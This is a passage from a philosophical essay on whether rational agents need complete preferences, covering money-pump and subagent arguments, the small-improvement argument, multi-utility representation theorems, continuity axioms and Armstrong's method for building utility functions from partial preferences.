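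In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that gaps in an agent's preferences need not harm it. An agent that gave up what it had only for something it strictly preferred would never pay to end up back where it started. He described such an agent as a committee of utility maximizers, each of which can veto any change. His main example was a financial market, whose traders accept a deal only if none of them loses by it. No single utility function describes the market as a whole, because the deals it accepts depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

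Nate Soares persuaded him that this was wrong, and gives a version of their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Soares accepts that an agent without a utility function may be safe from exploitation, but objects that it can still pass up available gains. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will jointly receive one of two offers, with equal probability, and that they may not trade with each other. One offer gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes the offer that costs them a dollar, they get nothing. Soares argues that if they are smart, they will agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes.

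*Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, turns this into an argument that agents with incomplete preferences tend to complete them. John and David share a pizza and sometimes get the chance to trade it for another. Mushroom is worth 2 to John and 1 to David, anchovy 1 and 3, and pepperoni 3 and 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

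Suppose half the time they have mushroom and can change to anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can change to pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. If both give up their vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David. Both are better off on average, and together they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

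This agreement can fail if one kind of exchange is much more common than the other. Suppose they start with anchovy three-quarters of the time. Giving up both vetoes would then reduce David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would get anchovy much less often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They then have anchovy three-quarters of the time, as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom the rest of the time. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

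The argument applies whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The agent can add preferences at random, with the probabilities set so that C comes up as often as before, and so move some probability from A to B. If there are no three such options, the absence of a preference behaves like indifference, and a utility function can represent the agent. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent without a utility function can improve in this way. This includes the job seeker, who prefers A+ to A and ranks neither against B.

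Wentworth and Lorell offer this as the core of an argument, not a rigorous proof, and they list several weaknesses. If John and David disagree about how likely each trade is, there may be no contract that suits them both. The setting is also odd because John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this does happen when a designer or evolution fixes an agent's preferences in advance.

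Thornley develops the last point in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. An agent that can see the whole series of exchanges can avoid the loss by planning, and one that can't will never know that it missed anything, so neither has a reason to change its preferences. A designer who sees further than the agent has a reason to complete them, but Thornley shows that this doesn't always help. Suppose the agent will choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, and the other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+. An agent that can't foresee these offers chooses wrongly with probability 1/2, whether it always takes A, always takes B or chooses at random. If the first case has probability 0.6, always taking B reduces the chance of a mistake only to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead doesn't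 need complete preferences to avoid the mistake.

### Two offers to one person

The job seeker can face the same problem as Alice and Bob on her own. Suppose she has taken a job and expects her employer to propose one of two changes to it, each with probability 1/2. One change would add 4 to her career score and subtract 1 from her home score (+4, −1). The other is (−1, +4). She can decide in advance which changes to accept.

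| Policy | Expected change in u1 | Expected change in u2 | Weights on u1 for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | none |
| Accept only (+4, −1) | 2 | −0.5 | above 4/5 |
| Accept only (−1, +4) | −0.5 | 2 | below 1/5 |
| Accept both | 1.5 | 1.5 | between 1/5 and 4/5 |

If she refuses every change that lowers either score, she refuses both. Accepting both would raise each score by 1.5 on average, so she prefers it to refusing both. If she starts from the habit of refusing, accepting both is the only policy in the table she would prefer to switch to, because each of the other two lowers one of the scores by half a point.

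This is much less than a complete order. An agent who accepts both changes could have any weight from 1/5 to 4/5. The weights at which her choices change, 1/2 for A against B and 1/3 for A+ against B, both lie inside that range, so the policy doesn't determine which job she should take in either case. The other two policies in the table are also undominated. If she had started by accepting only the first change, she would not prefer to accept both, because she would be giving up half a point of career for two points at home.

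Someone could also question whether she prefers accepting both, since she will end up with either (+4, −1) or (−1, +4) and prefers neither to no change. She does prefer accepting both if the two functions represent her preferences over lotteries as well as over sure things, because each function gives this lottery a higher expected utility than no change. An agent that used the two scores to rank only sure things would need a separate reason to rank lotteries the same way.

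The doubt disappears if both changes are certain to be offered, one after the other, because accepting both then adds 3 to each score. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar case against imprecise probabilities. One bet loses $10 if some proposition is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse, so someone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. An agent without a precise probability for the proposition may find it permissible to turn down each bet as it comes. Elga concluded that rational agents have precise probabilities. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not established this. The job seeker can respond as she did to the money pump, by letting what she has already refused determine her second choice.

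### Why good policies look like weighted sums

Every policy in the table except the dominated one is best for some weight. If the agent can mix policies at random, the same is true of every undominated policy, however many policies there are.

Each policy can be drawn as a point on a graph, with its expected u1 score on the horizontal axis and its expected u2 score on the vertical axis. An agent that can choose between two policies at random, with any probabilities, can reach every point on the straight line between them, so the points it can reach form a convex region, one without dents or holes. The points that are better than an undominated policy on both scores lie above it and to its right, and none of them is in the region. Because the region is convex, a straight line through the policy separates those better points from it. The line can't slope upwards, because it would then run through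 the better points. So wu1 + (1−w)u2 is constant along the line for some w from 0 to 1, and no point in the region has a higher value. The undominated policy therefore maximizes that weighted sum. With more than two utility functions, the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane, and mathematicians call the general result the supporting hyperplane theorem.

Conversely, if a policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two scores, no other policy can beat it on both, because any policy that did would have a higher sum.

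Whether the agent can mix its policies matters. Suppose it has only three, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on u1 and u2, and can't mix them. Neither of the first two beats (4, 4) on both scores, but no weighted average of the scores ranks (4, 4) highest. (4, 4) beats the first policy only if the weight on u1 is below 0.4, and the second only if that weight is above 0.6. If the agent can toss a fair coin between the first two policies, it gets (5, 5) on average, which dominates (4, 4).

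The mathematician Abraham Wald proved a result of the same form about statistical methods in the 1940s. In his setting, the possible states of the world replace the utility functions, a method's expected loss in each state replaces a policy's scores, and the weights are prior probabilities. His complete class theorem implies, roughly, that any method that no other method dominates either minimizes expected loss under some prior or is a limit of methods that do.

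When an agent foresees more trades, fewer weights fit its choices. Suppose the job seeker's employer might also propose (+3, −2) or (−2, +3), and that all four changes are equally likely. Accepting all four raises each score by 1 on average, compared with 0.75 if she accepts only the original two. To accept all four, she must have a weight between 2/5 and 3/5. If she also accepts changes that add 1.1 to either score and take 1 from the other, the weight must lie between about 0.476 and 0.524. In Pettigrew's random choices, every rate of exchange between the two scores can come up, so any undominated way of choosing agrees with a single fixed weight, except in cases that have probability zero.

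She also has to use the same weight throughout. If she chose between random pairs of jobs with a weight of 0.9 in half of her choices and 0.1 in the other half, she would average about 0.59 on each score, less than the 0.617 she would average with a weight of 1/2. Yet each weight is undominated when she uses it alone.

So an agent that foresees enough trades and wastes nothing will behave as if its preferences were complete. This is a much better argument for completeness than the two offers alone, and it doesn't rely on anyone trying to exploit the agent. But it doesn't show which weight the agent must use, only that it must use one consistently.

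### New preferences or only a plan

When the job seeker accepts both changes, she may have come to value career and home at some fixed rate of exchange, or she may merely have made a plan. Both explanations predict the same behaviour when the employer makes one of the expected proposals, but they differ in other situations. For example, if a friend asks whether she would rather have A or B, she can answer if she has adopted a new complete order, but a plan alone would not give her an answer.

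They also differ when the odds change. Suppose the employer will propose (+4, −1) with probability 0.9 and (−1, +4) with probability 0.1. Accepting both now changes her scores by 3.5 and −0.5 on average, so she no longer prefers it to refusing both. She can still gain on both scores by using a random contract like the one in the pizza example. If she always accepts (−1, +4) and accepts (+4, −1) a quarter of the time, she gains an average of 0.8 on career and 0.175 at home.

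An agent that maximizes a weighted sum would leave the first change to chance only if it were indifferent to that change, which requires a weight of exactly 1/5. Every undominated policy that she prefers to refusing both now has this weight. If we swap the two probabilities, the required weight is 4/5. At a weight of 1/5, one point at home is worth four points of career, and at 4/5, one point of career is worth four points at home. The two cases differ only in the employer's habits, and it is hard to see why those habits should reveal or determine how much she cares about her family.

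Wentworth and Lorell grant something close to this. They note that the value of holding a particular pizza can change as the pair learn more about what other people will trade, and that the pair may have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed set of preferences. This concession matters because an agent that revises its weight whenever its forecasts change doesn't have the stable utility function that the argument was supposed to produce.

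A single person also has less need of a contract than a committee does. When someone offers anchovy for mushroom, John strictly prefers to refuse, so David needs his promise. The job seeker contains no such member to restrain, unless we take her to be literally a committee. When her employer proposes (+4, −1), she doesn't prefer to refuse, so she can accept without overriding any preference. Her loss comes from a habit of refusing any offer that lowers one of her scores, which is optional. Thornley makes this point in his comment, and proposes that the agent instead compare whole series of trades and discard the dominated ones. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen argues formally that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow strictly dominated strategies.

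Wentworth fairly replies that in Thornley's examples the agent never actively prefers its gaps to a completion. Thornley concedes that this remains an issue for him, because turning a gap into a preference won't make an agent do anything it now disprefers. Weighted sums support both points. An agent that uses one weight throughout always has an undominated policy, so the job seeker can complete her order without ending up with a policy that some other policy beats on both scores. A sensible plan removes her reason to complete her preferences without giving her a reason not to. Many completions also pass the weaker version of Pettigrew's test, so she can't use it to decide between them and her present order.

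An agent might also care about the gaps themselves. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, by Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, proposes a model in which people dislike having options they can't compare. In the simplest form, called intrinsic aversion, one such pair in a set of options is enough to make the set less attractive. Someone like this has a reason to fill a gap even if she never expects to trade. But other people may value keeping their options open, or may think that a person who could say how many promotions her family life was worth would be worse for it. If the job seeker feels this way, a complete order would deprive her of something that neither of her two scores measures.

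### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to reform

So far the job seeker has been able to compare her policies because her preferences don't conflict. It is less clear that an agent with conflicting preferences has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent.

Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She will buy an apple for $2 and then sell it for $1. An observer would say she has lost a dollar, but by her own preferences she has lost nothing, because $2 is worth an apple and an apple is worth $1. If she keeps trading at these prices, she can get from any sum of money to any other through trades she doesn't mind. The problem may spread to other goods, since if a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is also worth both one apple and two apples. When she considers whether to make her preferences coherent, she can find as much support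 in them for leaving them alone or making them worse as for fixing them.

The same goes for the dean's candidate. If we tell him that he lost $60 for nothing, he can reply that he paid for three improvements, each worth more to him than the money. We are asking him to give his preference for more money over less greater weight than the other three, which his preferences as a whole don't require.

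This argument may prove too much. People with slightly inconsistent preferences don't regard everything as equally good, just as people who hold one contradictory pair of beliefs don't go on to believe everything. When they notice a conflict, they usually resolve it by becoming more coherent. Perhaps they have further preferences about how to settle conflicts, or trust some of their judgments more than others. Either would give them a reason to revise their preferences, but an agent could lack both.

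An agent can also face pressure to become coherent without having a reason to. A trader that keeps paying for trades that lead back to where it started will run out of money, and a designer may replace a machine that wastes resources. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that this is why we should expect advanced agents not to have cyclic preferences, since an agent that considers only the next trade would be satisfied at every step. Such selection can explain why surviving agents are coherent even if none of them saw a reason to change.

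Unlike the dean's candidate, whose preferences are cyclic, the job seeker has only gaps in hers, so she can condemn her old habit without first deciding which of her preferences to trust. When she compares accepting both changes with refusing both, her two functions favour accepting, and none of her other preferences favours refusing.

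## The view that some gaps should stay

The job seeker can give up her habit of refusing offers and still have no view on whether job A is better than job B. Some philosophers and economists think it can be rational for her never to form one. They think this gap in her preferences accurately reflects what she cares about, and that any number ranking A against B would misrepresent it.

Doubts about completeness are as old as expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the axiom very dubious and thought a utility with several components might replace it, but as McCarthy and colleagues note, they didn't develop the idea. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave several reasons why a rational person might not rank every pair of lotteries. Some pairs are so hypothetical that she will never face them, and others are too complicated for her intuitions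 to guide her. She may also have only rough preferences. For example, she might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed, but be unable to name the chance at which she would switch. Aumann doubted that it was rational to force her to name one.

These reasons show that completeness is hard for people to satisfy, but not that a gap could survive unlimited time and thought. The cocoa drinker might find her switching point after a few more sips, and she doesn't need to think about hypothetical lotteries in advance if she has a method for ranking them on demand. A defender of permanent gaps needs a case in which more thought wouldn't close the gap.

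### The small-improvement argument

The usual example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and after thinking it over she prefers neither career. We then raise the lawyer's salary a little. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (2023), sets out the standard argument in steps, which for these careers are as follows.

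1. She doesn't prefer law to the clarinet, or the clarinet to law.
2. She prefers better-paid law to law.
3. She doesn't prefer better-paid law to the clarinet.
4. If she preferred better-paid law to law and were indifferent between law and the clarinet, she would prefer better-paid law to the clarinet.
5. So she isn't indifferent between law and the clarinet.

Steps 1 and 5 together mean that she has a gap. Step 2 is hard to deny, and steps 1 and 3 describe her preferences, which seem reasonable enough. Step 4 applies a principle called PI-transitivity (for preference and indifference), which follows from ordinary transitivity. In 1954 Leonard Savage suggested testing apparent indifference with a small bonus, and in 1974 Ronald de Sousa turned that idea into an argument.

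Ruth Chang, who has defended the argument at greatest length, applies it to value as well as preference. In her example, the question is whether a career in law or philosophy is better, and the raise is $1,000. The steps are the same, but the conclusion is about the value of the careers and would hold whatever anyone preferred.

Raleigh objects that the same example can be used to argue against transitivity instead. If we keep steps 1 to 3 but assume completeness rather than transitivity, the person in the example must be indifferent between law and the clarinet, since she prefers neither to the other. But she prefers better-paid law to law and doesn't prefer it to the clarinet, so PI-transitivity fails. The example shows only that her preferences can't satisfy both completeness and transitivity, and it gives no reason to drop completeness rather than transitivity.

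Some versions of the argument appear to avoid the problem by replacing law with the clarinet in step 2, on the grounds that the two are equally good. Raleigh replies that being equally good is not the same as being identical, and that a rule allowing such replacements already implies PI-transitivity. He also cites a study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter suggesting that most people would violate transitivity in hard cases like this one.

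So the defender of gaps needs a separate reason to trust transitivity, and the usual one is a money-pump argument. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that this argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. Anyone who used it to support step 4 could therefore no longer rely on it after reaching the conclusion. Other considerations point in different directions. Raleigh mentions that Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue from the way we use comparative words that preferences are always complete, while John Broome thought the linguistic evidence favoured transitivity but not completeness. Raleigh's own weak intuition is that transitivity is closer to the ordinary idea of choosing rationally.

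A condition weaker than transitivity is enough to establish a gap, though. Van Hees and colleagues use Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. Suppose she is indifferent between law and the clarinet. If she also thought the clarinet at least as good as better-paid law, her preferences would form a forbidden cycle, with law at least as good as the clarinet, the clarinet at least as good as better-paid law, and better-paid law strictly better than law. So she doesn't think the clarinet is at least as good as better-paid law, and by step 3 she doesn't prefer better-paid law to the clarinet either, which leaves a gap between the two. If she isn't indifferent between law and the clarinet, the gap is between those two instead. The argument therefore shows that she has a gap, but not which pair of options it lies between.

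This helps the defender of gaps, because anyone who reverses the argument has to accept the cycle. Van Hees and colleagues go further, claiming that Suzumura consistency excludes money pumps. That claim is hasty if it is meant to cover pumps like the recruiter's, in which the agent's preferences permit each swap without requiring it.

They also show that the example alone doesn't prove a gap. Suppose she regards the clarinet as equal to each law career but prefers the better-paid law career to the other. Her ranking is complete and has no cycle of strict preferences, and both the better-paid law career and the clarinet are at least as good as every other option. If rational choice required only that such an option exist, she could choose rationally with complete preferences.

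But such a ranking doesn't help anyone who wants her to adopt a totalizing utility function, because a utility function requires transitivity as well as completeness. If better-paid law had a higher number than law, and the clarinet's number were at least as high as better-paid law's, then the clarinet would have a higher number than law, and she would prefer it to law, contrary to step 1. So if her three judgments are rational, a rational person can have preferences that no utility function represents, whether those preferences violate completeness or transitivity. Raleigh's objection therefore weakens the argument much less as a case against totalizing than as a case for incompleteness.

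Small changes other than a raise could also reveal a gap. Van Hees and colleagues consider small worsenings and changes the agent doesn't care about. A music lover has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009, and she likes his second Amsterdam concert exactly as much as the first. Yet she prefers the second concert to the opera because of one song. If indifference is transitive, she can't be indifferent between the first concert and the opera, so she has a gap between them. This is a weaker case than the careers because her judgments conflict with full transitivity even if we grant her the gap. She prefers the second concert to the opera and likes the first just as much as the second, so she should prefer the first to the opera too.

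### Whether there is a ranking to find

People can agree that the three judgments about the careers are reasonable but disagree about why. What the agent should do about the judgments depends on why they are reasonable.

Raz thinks the values themselves don't rank the careers. He calls two options incommensurable (van Hees and colleagues say incomparable) if neither is better and some third option is or could be better than one of them but not the other. On his view a completion is a mistake, because it has to treat either law or the clarinet as more desirable, or the two as equally desirable, and none of these is true. A weight that ranks the two careers also fixes exactly how much money would make up for a lost hour of music, and the agent's values don't support that exchange rate.

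Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She thinks they are on a par, which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. On her view, completing the order is again a mistake, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so numbers can't express parity. She also objects to incomplete orders, because they treat options that are on a par the same as options that can't be compared at all, and she thinks these are different.

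Broome has explored another possibility, that "better than" is vague. In a series of law careers that runs from miserable to magnificent, each could be slightly better than the one before. The clarinet career is clearly better than the law careers at the start and clearly worse than those at the end, but for a stretch in the middle it may be indeterminate whether it is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is tall. A completion would then draw a sharp line somewhere in that stretch. This would not exactly be a mistake, provided the line is treated as a decision and not a discovery. A club that admits only tall people can likewise decide that "tall" means over 180 centimetres without claiming that the word always meant that.

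Gustafsson argues that the difference between indeterminate and incomplete preferences is crucial. If the musician's preferences are incomplete, she definitely has no weak preference in either direction. If they are indeterminate, it may be definite that she has a weak preference in one direction or the other, but indeterminate which. In that case she doesn't violate completeness, and the small-improvement argument fails because, however we make her preferences precise, at least one of steps 1 to 3 is false. Gustafsson also finds that the money-pump argument for transitivity works if rational preferences may be indeterminate but must be complete. Someone who defends gaps by appealing to vagueness may therefore end up defending completeness.

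Donald Regan rejects the three judgments. He argues that a fully rational person would never be justified in concluding that neither career is better and that a raise makes no difference. She should conclude only that she doesn't know how the careers compare. If he is right, completing the order means discovering how the options compare, and the agent can get it wrong.

Ignorance explains well why she can't say which career is better, but less well why she has no preference about which to take, because an agent can choose sensibly between options without knowing which is better. Suppose the job seeker thinks there is a correct weight on her career score and regards every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A and B then have an expected value of 4.5 each, and A+ has 5.5. A+ is better than B only if the weight is above 1/3, so she is only two-thirds sure that it is better, but she should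 still take it. Therefore, if a small improvement doesn't settle her choice, either she can't assign probabilities to the weights or there is no correct weight for her to be ignorant of.

Regan's view therefore gives the job seeker a reason to adopt a totalizing function right away as an estimate and revise it as she learns more, while Raz and Chang give her a reason not to. She could still act as if she had a fixed weight when she expects a long series of trades, since trading consistently keeps her from wasting opportunities. But on their view she shouldn't mistake that weight for a judgment about what her family is worth.

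Different gaps may have different explanations. The cocoa drinker probably has a gap because she hasn't tried enough mixtures, and it would be odd to say that cocoa and coffee have incommensurable values. The choice between careers is a much better candidate for a permanent gap, because the person may know all about both and still be unable to rank them.

### Expected utility without completeness

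Economists took some time to work out a theory without completeness, but it is about as exact as the orthodox theory, so it is not too loose to be useful.

Aumann kept the other axioms, with a weaker form of continuity, and showed that for a finite set of outcomes there is still a utility function u such that if the agent prefers X to Y, X has the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent between them, their expected utilities are equal. The converse fails, since with equal weights on the job seeker's two scores, A+ is worth 5.5 and B is worth 4.5, but she doesn't prefer A+ to B. The function also isn't unique, even allowing for changes of scale, because every weight strictly between 0 and 1 gives another function that meets these conditions.

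Each of these functions is a totalizing utility function, so Aumann's theorem guarantees that an agent of this kind has at least one available. It doesn't follow that she should adopt it. She can still safely use one to choose, because she prefers no other available option to the one with the highest expected utility. But she may overlook some acceptable options this way, such as the undominated policy worth (4, 4) from the earlier example, which no weighted sum ranks highest.

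Aumann later corrected some of his other results. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, as the job seeker's two scores define hers, or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original. He published another correction in 2019.

A single utility function can't show where the gaps are, but a set of functions can, as Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). Their theorem covers outcomes that form a compact metric space, such as the amounts of money between two fixed limits. Suppose the agent's weak preferences are reflexive, transitive and closed, and satisfy independence. Closed means that if one sequence of lotteries approaches X and another approaches Y, and she weakly prefers each lottery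 in the first sequence to its counterpart in the second, then she weakly prefers X to Y. Then a set of continuous utility functions represents her preferences, as the two scores represent the job seeker's. She weakly prefers one lottery to another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility, so the set captures every preference and every gap.

The set is also nearly unique. We can rescale its functions, add constants, include mixtures or take limits, and the order stays the same. Two sets represent the same order only if we can get from one to the other by changes like these. An agent's preferences here determine a range of utility functions in much the same sense that, in the orthodox theory, they determine a single function up to a choice of scale. They don't indicate which function in the range is the right one.

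This lets us measure how wide a gap is. If we raise both of job A's scores by the same amount, the job seeker will prefer the result to B once the raise reaches 3 points, because A's home score then equals B's score of 6. If on reflection she considers only weights from 0.3 to 0.7, a raise of 1.2 points is enough, because at a weight of 0.3, A is worth 3.9 and B is worth 5.1. She has then filled some of her gaps and kept others, including the one between A+ and B. An agent that distrusts part of its indecision can likewise fill some gaps without completing its preferences.

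A function in a representing set may score two options equally even though the agent strictly prefers one, as the job seeker's career score does when it gets all the weight. McCarthy and colleagues prove that if an order has a representing set and at least one function of Aumann's kind, it has a representing set in which every function preserves every strict preference. For the job seeker, this set contains all the weighted sums with weights strictly between 0 and 1, and her order consists of exactly the rankings they all share. If she adopted just one of these sums, she would add every ranking it gives that the others don't all share.

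McCarthy and colleagues also extend the theory beyond lotteries to mixture spaces, which are collections of objects that can be mixed in proportions as lotteries can. An order that satisfies independence has a representing set only if it also satisfies mixture continuity, the version of the continuity axiom that doesn't mention indifference and that the job seeker satisfies. Mixture continuity is sufficient when the space has a finite or countably infinite number of dimensions. But they were surprised to find that every space with uncountably many dimensions has an order that satisfies both axioms and has no representing set.

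They fill much of this hole with a condition they call countable domination. One improvement dominates another if some finite multiple of the first is at least as large as the second. For the job seeker, an improvement to both scores dominates every other improvement, however large. Countable domination requires a countable, possibly infinite, list of improvements that includes, for any given improvement, one that dominates it. Together with mixture continuity, this condition guarantees a representing set, but it isn't necessary for one. An agent who scores options on an infinite sequence of criteria, with no restriction on the scores, violates the condition even though the criteria are a representing set.

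Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, answered a related question that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had left open. He showed that when each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes, independence and a suitable continuity condition guarantee a representing set if the lotteries are built from a finite or countable set of outcomes. If that set is uncountable, a representing set may not exist. These failures involve very large spaces of options and do not affect someone choosing between a handful of jobs.

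### How continuity can bring completeness back

Some combinations of continuity axioms imply completeness, so axioms that look merely technical can bear on whether an agent can compare careers. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved this for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. He assumes that the agent's weak preferences are reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence, and that the agent strictly prefers at least one lottery to another. If the preferences satisfy any two of the following conditions, they also satisfy the third.

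- Herstein-Milnor continuity: for all lotteries X, Y and Z, the set of probabilities p at which pX + (1−p)Y ≽ Z is closed, which means that it contains its own boundary points.
- The Archimedean axiom: if X ≻ Y, then for any lottery Z there is some p strictly between 0 and 1 at which pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y.
- Completeness.

The requirement of at least one strict preference matters because an agent that couldn't compare any two different lotteries would satisfy both continuity conditions and be as far from complete as possible.

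The job seeker satisfies Herstein-Milnor continuity and has gaps, so she must violate the Archimedean axiom. She prefers a lottery that scores (6, 5) to job A, which scores (6, 3). If we mix in any chance of the awful job, which scores (0, 0), even one in a billion, the lottery's career score drops below 6 and she no longer prefers it to A.

An example shows why the two continuity conditions rule out gaps. A lottery gives her the dream job, worth (10, 10), with probability p and A otherwise, so it scores (6+4p, 3+7p). She prefers the lottery to B, which scores (3, 6), for every p from 1 down to 3/7, where the lottery matches B on time at home and beats it on career. At any lower p there is a gap, so her preference disappears without her ever being indifferent.

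An agent that satisfies both conditions can't do this. By Herstein-Milnor continuity, there is a lowest p at which the lottery is at least as good as B. If this p is above 0, the agent must be indifferent between the lottery and B, because if it strictly preferred the lottery, then by the Archimedean axiom it would still prefer the lottery at some lower p. The lottery is better than A, because it offers some chance of the dream job, so B is better than A too. If the lowest p is 0, then A itself is at least as good as B. In both cases the agent ranks A against B. Dubra's full proof also covers pairs for which we can't assume a dream job, and relies on a theorem that David Schmeidler published in 1971.

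Completeness can enter a theory this way without ever being mentioned. As Aumann had already pointed out, the two continuity conditions are equivalent if an agent's preferences are complete and satisfy independence, so an author who takes completeness for granted can use either or both. Without completeness they are no longer equivalent, and an author who drops it but keeps both conditions leaves no room for gaps, unless the agent has no strict preferences. It would also be unfair to offer the theorem as an independent argument for completeness, because both conditions seem harmless mainly when we imagine preferences reversing by passing through indifference, and the dispute is about whether they must.

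The result is weaker for infinite-dimensional sets of options. According to *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (2018), the Archimedean axiom and mixture continuity together then imply only that comparability is an equivalence relation. This means the options fall into groups, and two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same group. If the agent has at least one strict preference, a modest strengthening of the Archimedean axiom restores completeness.

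A theory of permanent gaps has to give up one of the continuity conditions, and either choice has a drawback. The job seeker could keep the Archimedean axiom by strictly preferring an option only when it scores higher on both career and time at home. A tiny risk of the awful job would then never cancel a preference. But she would no longer prefer a job scoring (6, 5) to one scoring (6, 3), although it would give her more time at home and be just as good for her career. Most of the theorems on sets of utility functions keep mixture continuity instead. Under them she can still prefer the (6, 5) job, but an arbitrarily small risk of the awful job can turn that preference into a gap.

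## The view that gaps should be filled only when a choice needs it

If offers of A and B arrive on the same morning, the job seeker has to take one of them. On the least demanding of the four views, she should settle that comparison then, stay ready to change her mind about it, and leave the rest of her preference order as it is. After enough choices her order might be nearly complete, though she wouldn't be aiming for that.

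The case for this view is that completing a whole order at once is harder, or more arbitrary, than it looks, and that an agent that does so too early may lose the ability to correct the order.

### Filling one gap at a time

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that an order with gaps but no cycles always has a completion. The proof fills one gap at a time. If the order doesn't rank two options, one can be placed above the other. By transitivity, the higher option and everything above it must then rank above the lower option and everything below it. These additions can't create a cycle, since a cycle would mean that the order had already ranked the pair the other way. This step is repeated until no gaps remain. If there are infinitely many options, the proof needs the axiom of choice, which guarantees that a completion exists without giving a way to construct it.

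Incomplete preferences can usually be completed in many ways. Six strict orders of the four jobs A, A+, B and B+ keep A+ above A and B+ above B, but weighted sums of the job seeker's two scores produce only four of them. The other two rank A+ against B+ one way and A against B the other way. Suppose she prefers A+ to B+ and B to A. By independence, she must then prefer a coin toss between A+ and B to a coin toss between B+ and A. But both tosses score 5 on career and 5 on time at home, so she is indifferent between them. Szpilrajn's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an order that extends sensibly to lotteries. An agent that fills its gaps one at a time has to check each addition against independence as well as transitivity.

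The simplest way to fill a gap is to narrow the range of weights. If the job seeker chooses A over B because she judges it better, her weight on career must be above 1/2. That also ranks A+ above B but leaves the comparison between A and B+ open. If she later prefers B+ to A, the weight must lie between 1/2 and 2/3. Each judgment settles infinitely many comparisons between lotteries and leaves infinitely many unsettled, and she never has to choose an exact weight.

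She could also take A and infer nothing from it. That leaves her order unchanged, but she risks losing the gains from using one weight throughout. A provisional range lets her keep most of those gains and still change her mind.

### Armstrong's method

Completing the order all at once requires a rule for choosing among the completions. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, suggested one in *Toy model piece #1*, as part of a project to build a utility function out of a person's many limited preferences, which he calls partial preferences. Each comes from a single mental model, such as "the more people smile, the better the world is", which ranks only worlds that are otherwise alike.

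Armstrong first treats all the worlds in any cycle of a partial preference as equally good. He then links each world to the ones immediately above it, meaning those with no other world in between. He chooses the utility function U that minimizes the sum of (U(w′) − U(w))² over all links, where w′ is the better world in each link. U cannot give a better world a lower number than a worse one, and further conditions fix the scale and give each connected group of worlds an average utility of zero. Squaring penalizes one large difference more than several small ones, so the method spaces a simple chain of worlds evenly. For example, three worlds in a chain get −2, 0 and 2. A world that the preference doesn't mention gets 0.

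The job seeker's judgments about the four jobs form two chains of two. A and B each get −1, and A+ and B+ each get 1, the same ranking that a weight of 1/2 gives. If she then hears of A++, a further improvement on A+, the scores in the first chain become −2, 0 and 2, while B and B+ stay at −1 and 1. B now ranks above A, and B+ above A+, although she has learned nothing about how career compares with time at home.

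A commenter on the post found that near-copies can have the same effect. Adding two copies of a world, each with one atom in a different position, reverses the ranking of two other worlds. Armstrong replied that all the comparisons within a partial preference should carry equal weight, so a preference about single atoms belongs in a separate partial preference with a very low weight. This solves the problem with the atoms but not the one with A++, which is as real an improvement as A+ was.

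Another commenter imagined one preference among worlds where everyone's needs are met and a second among worlds of extreme poverty. Nothing connects the two groups, so both average zero, and the good worlds rank no higher on average than the bad ones. Armstrong answered that one should add a third preference, according to which extreme poverty is worse. He is surely right, but he concedes a good deal to the middle view, because someone has to ask the person when the ranking matters, and the number assigned before then is only provisional.

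Armstrong has marked this model as obsolete. In a later version, each preference has a strength, which is the intended difference in utility between the two outcomes, and U minimizes the weighted squared error between the intended and actual differences. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, all with strength 1, the three differences can't all equal 1. The method puts X and Z 4/3 apart, with Y halfway between them. For outcomes connected by a series of comparisons, the solution is unique up to adding a constant. For unconnected groups, Armstrong still uses the placeholder of setting their average utilities equal.

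### Orders that contain conflicts

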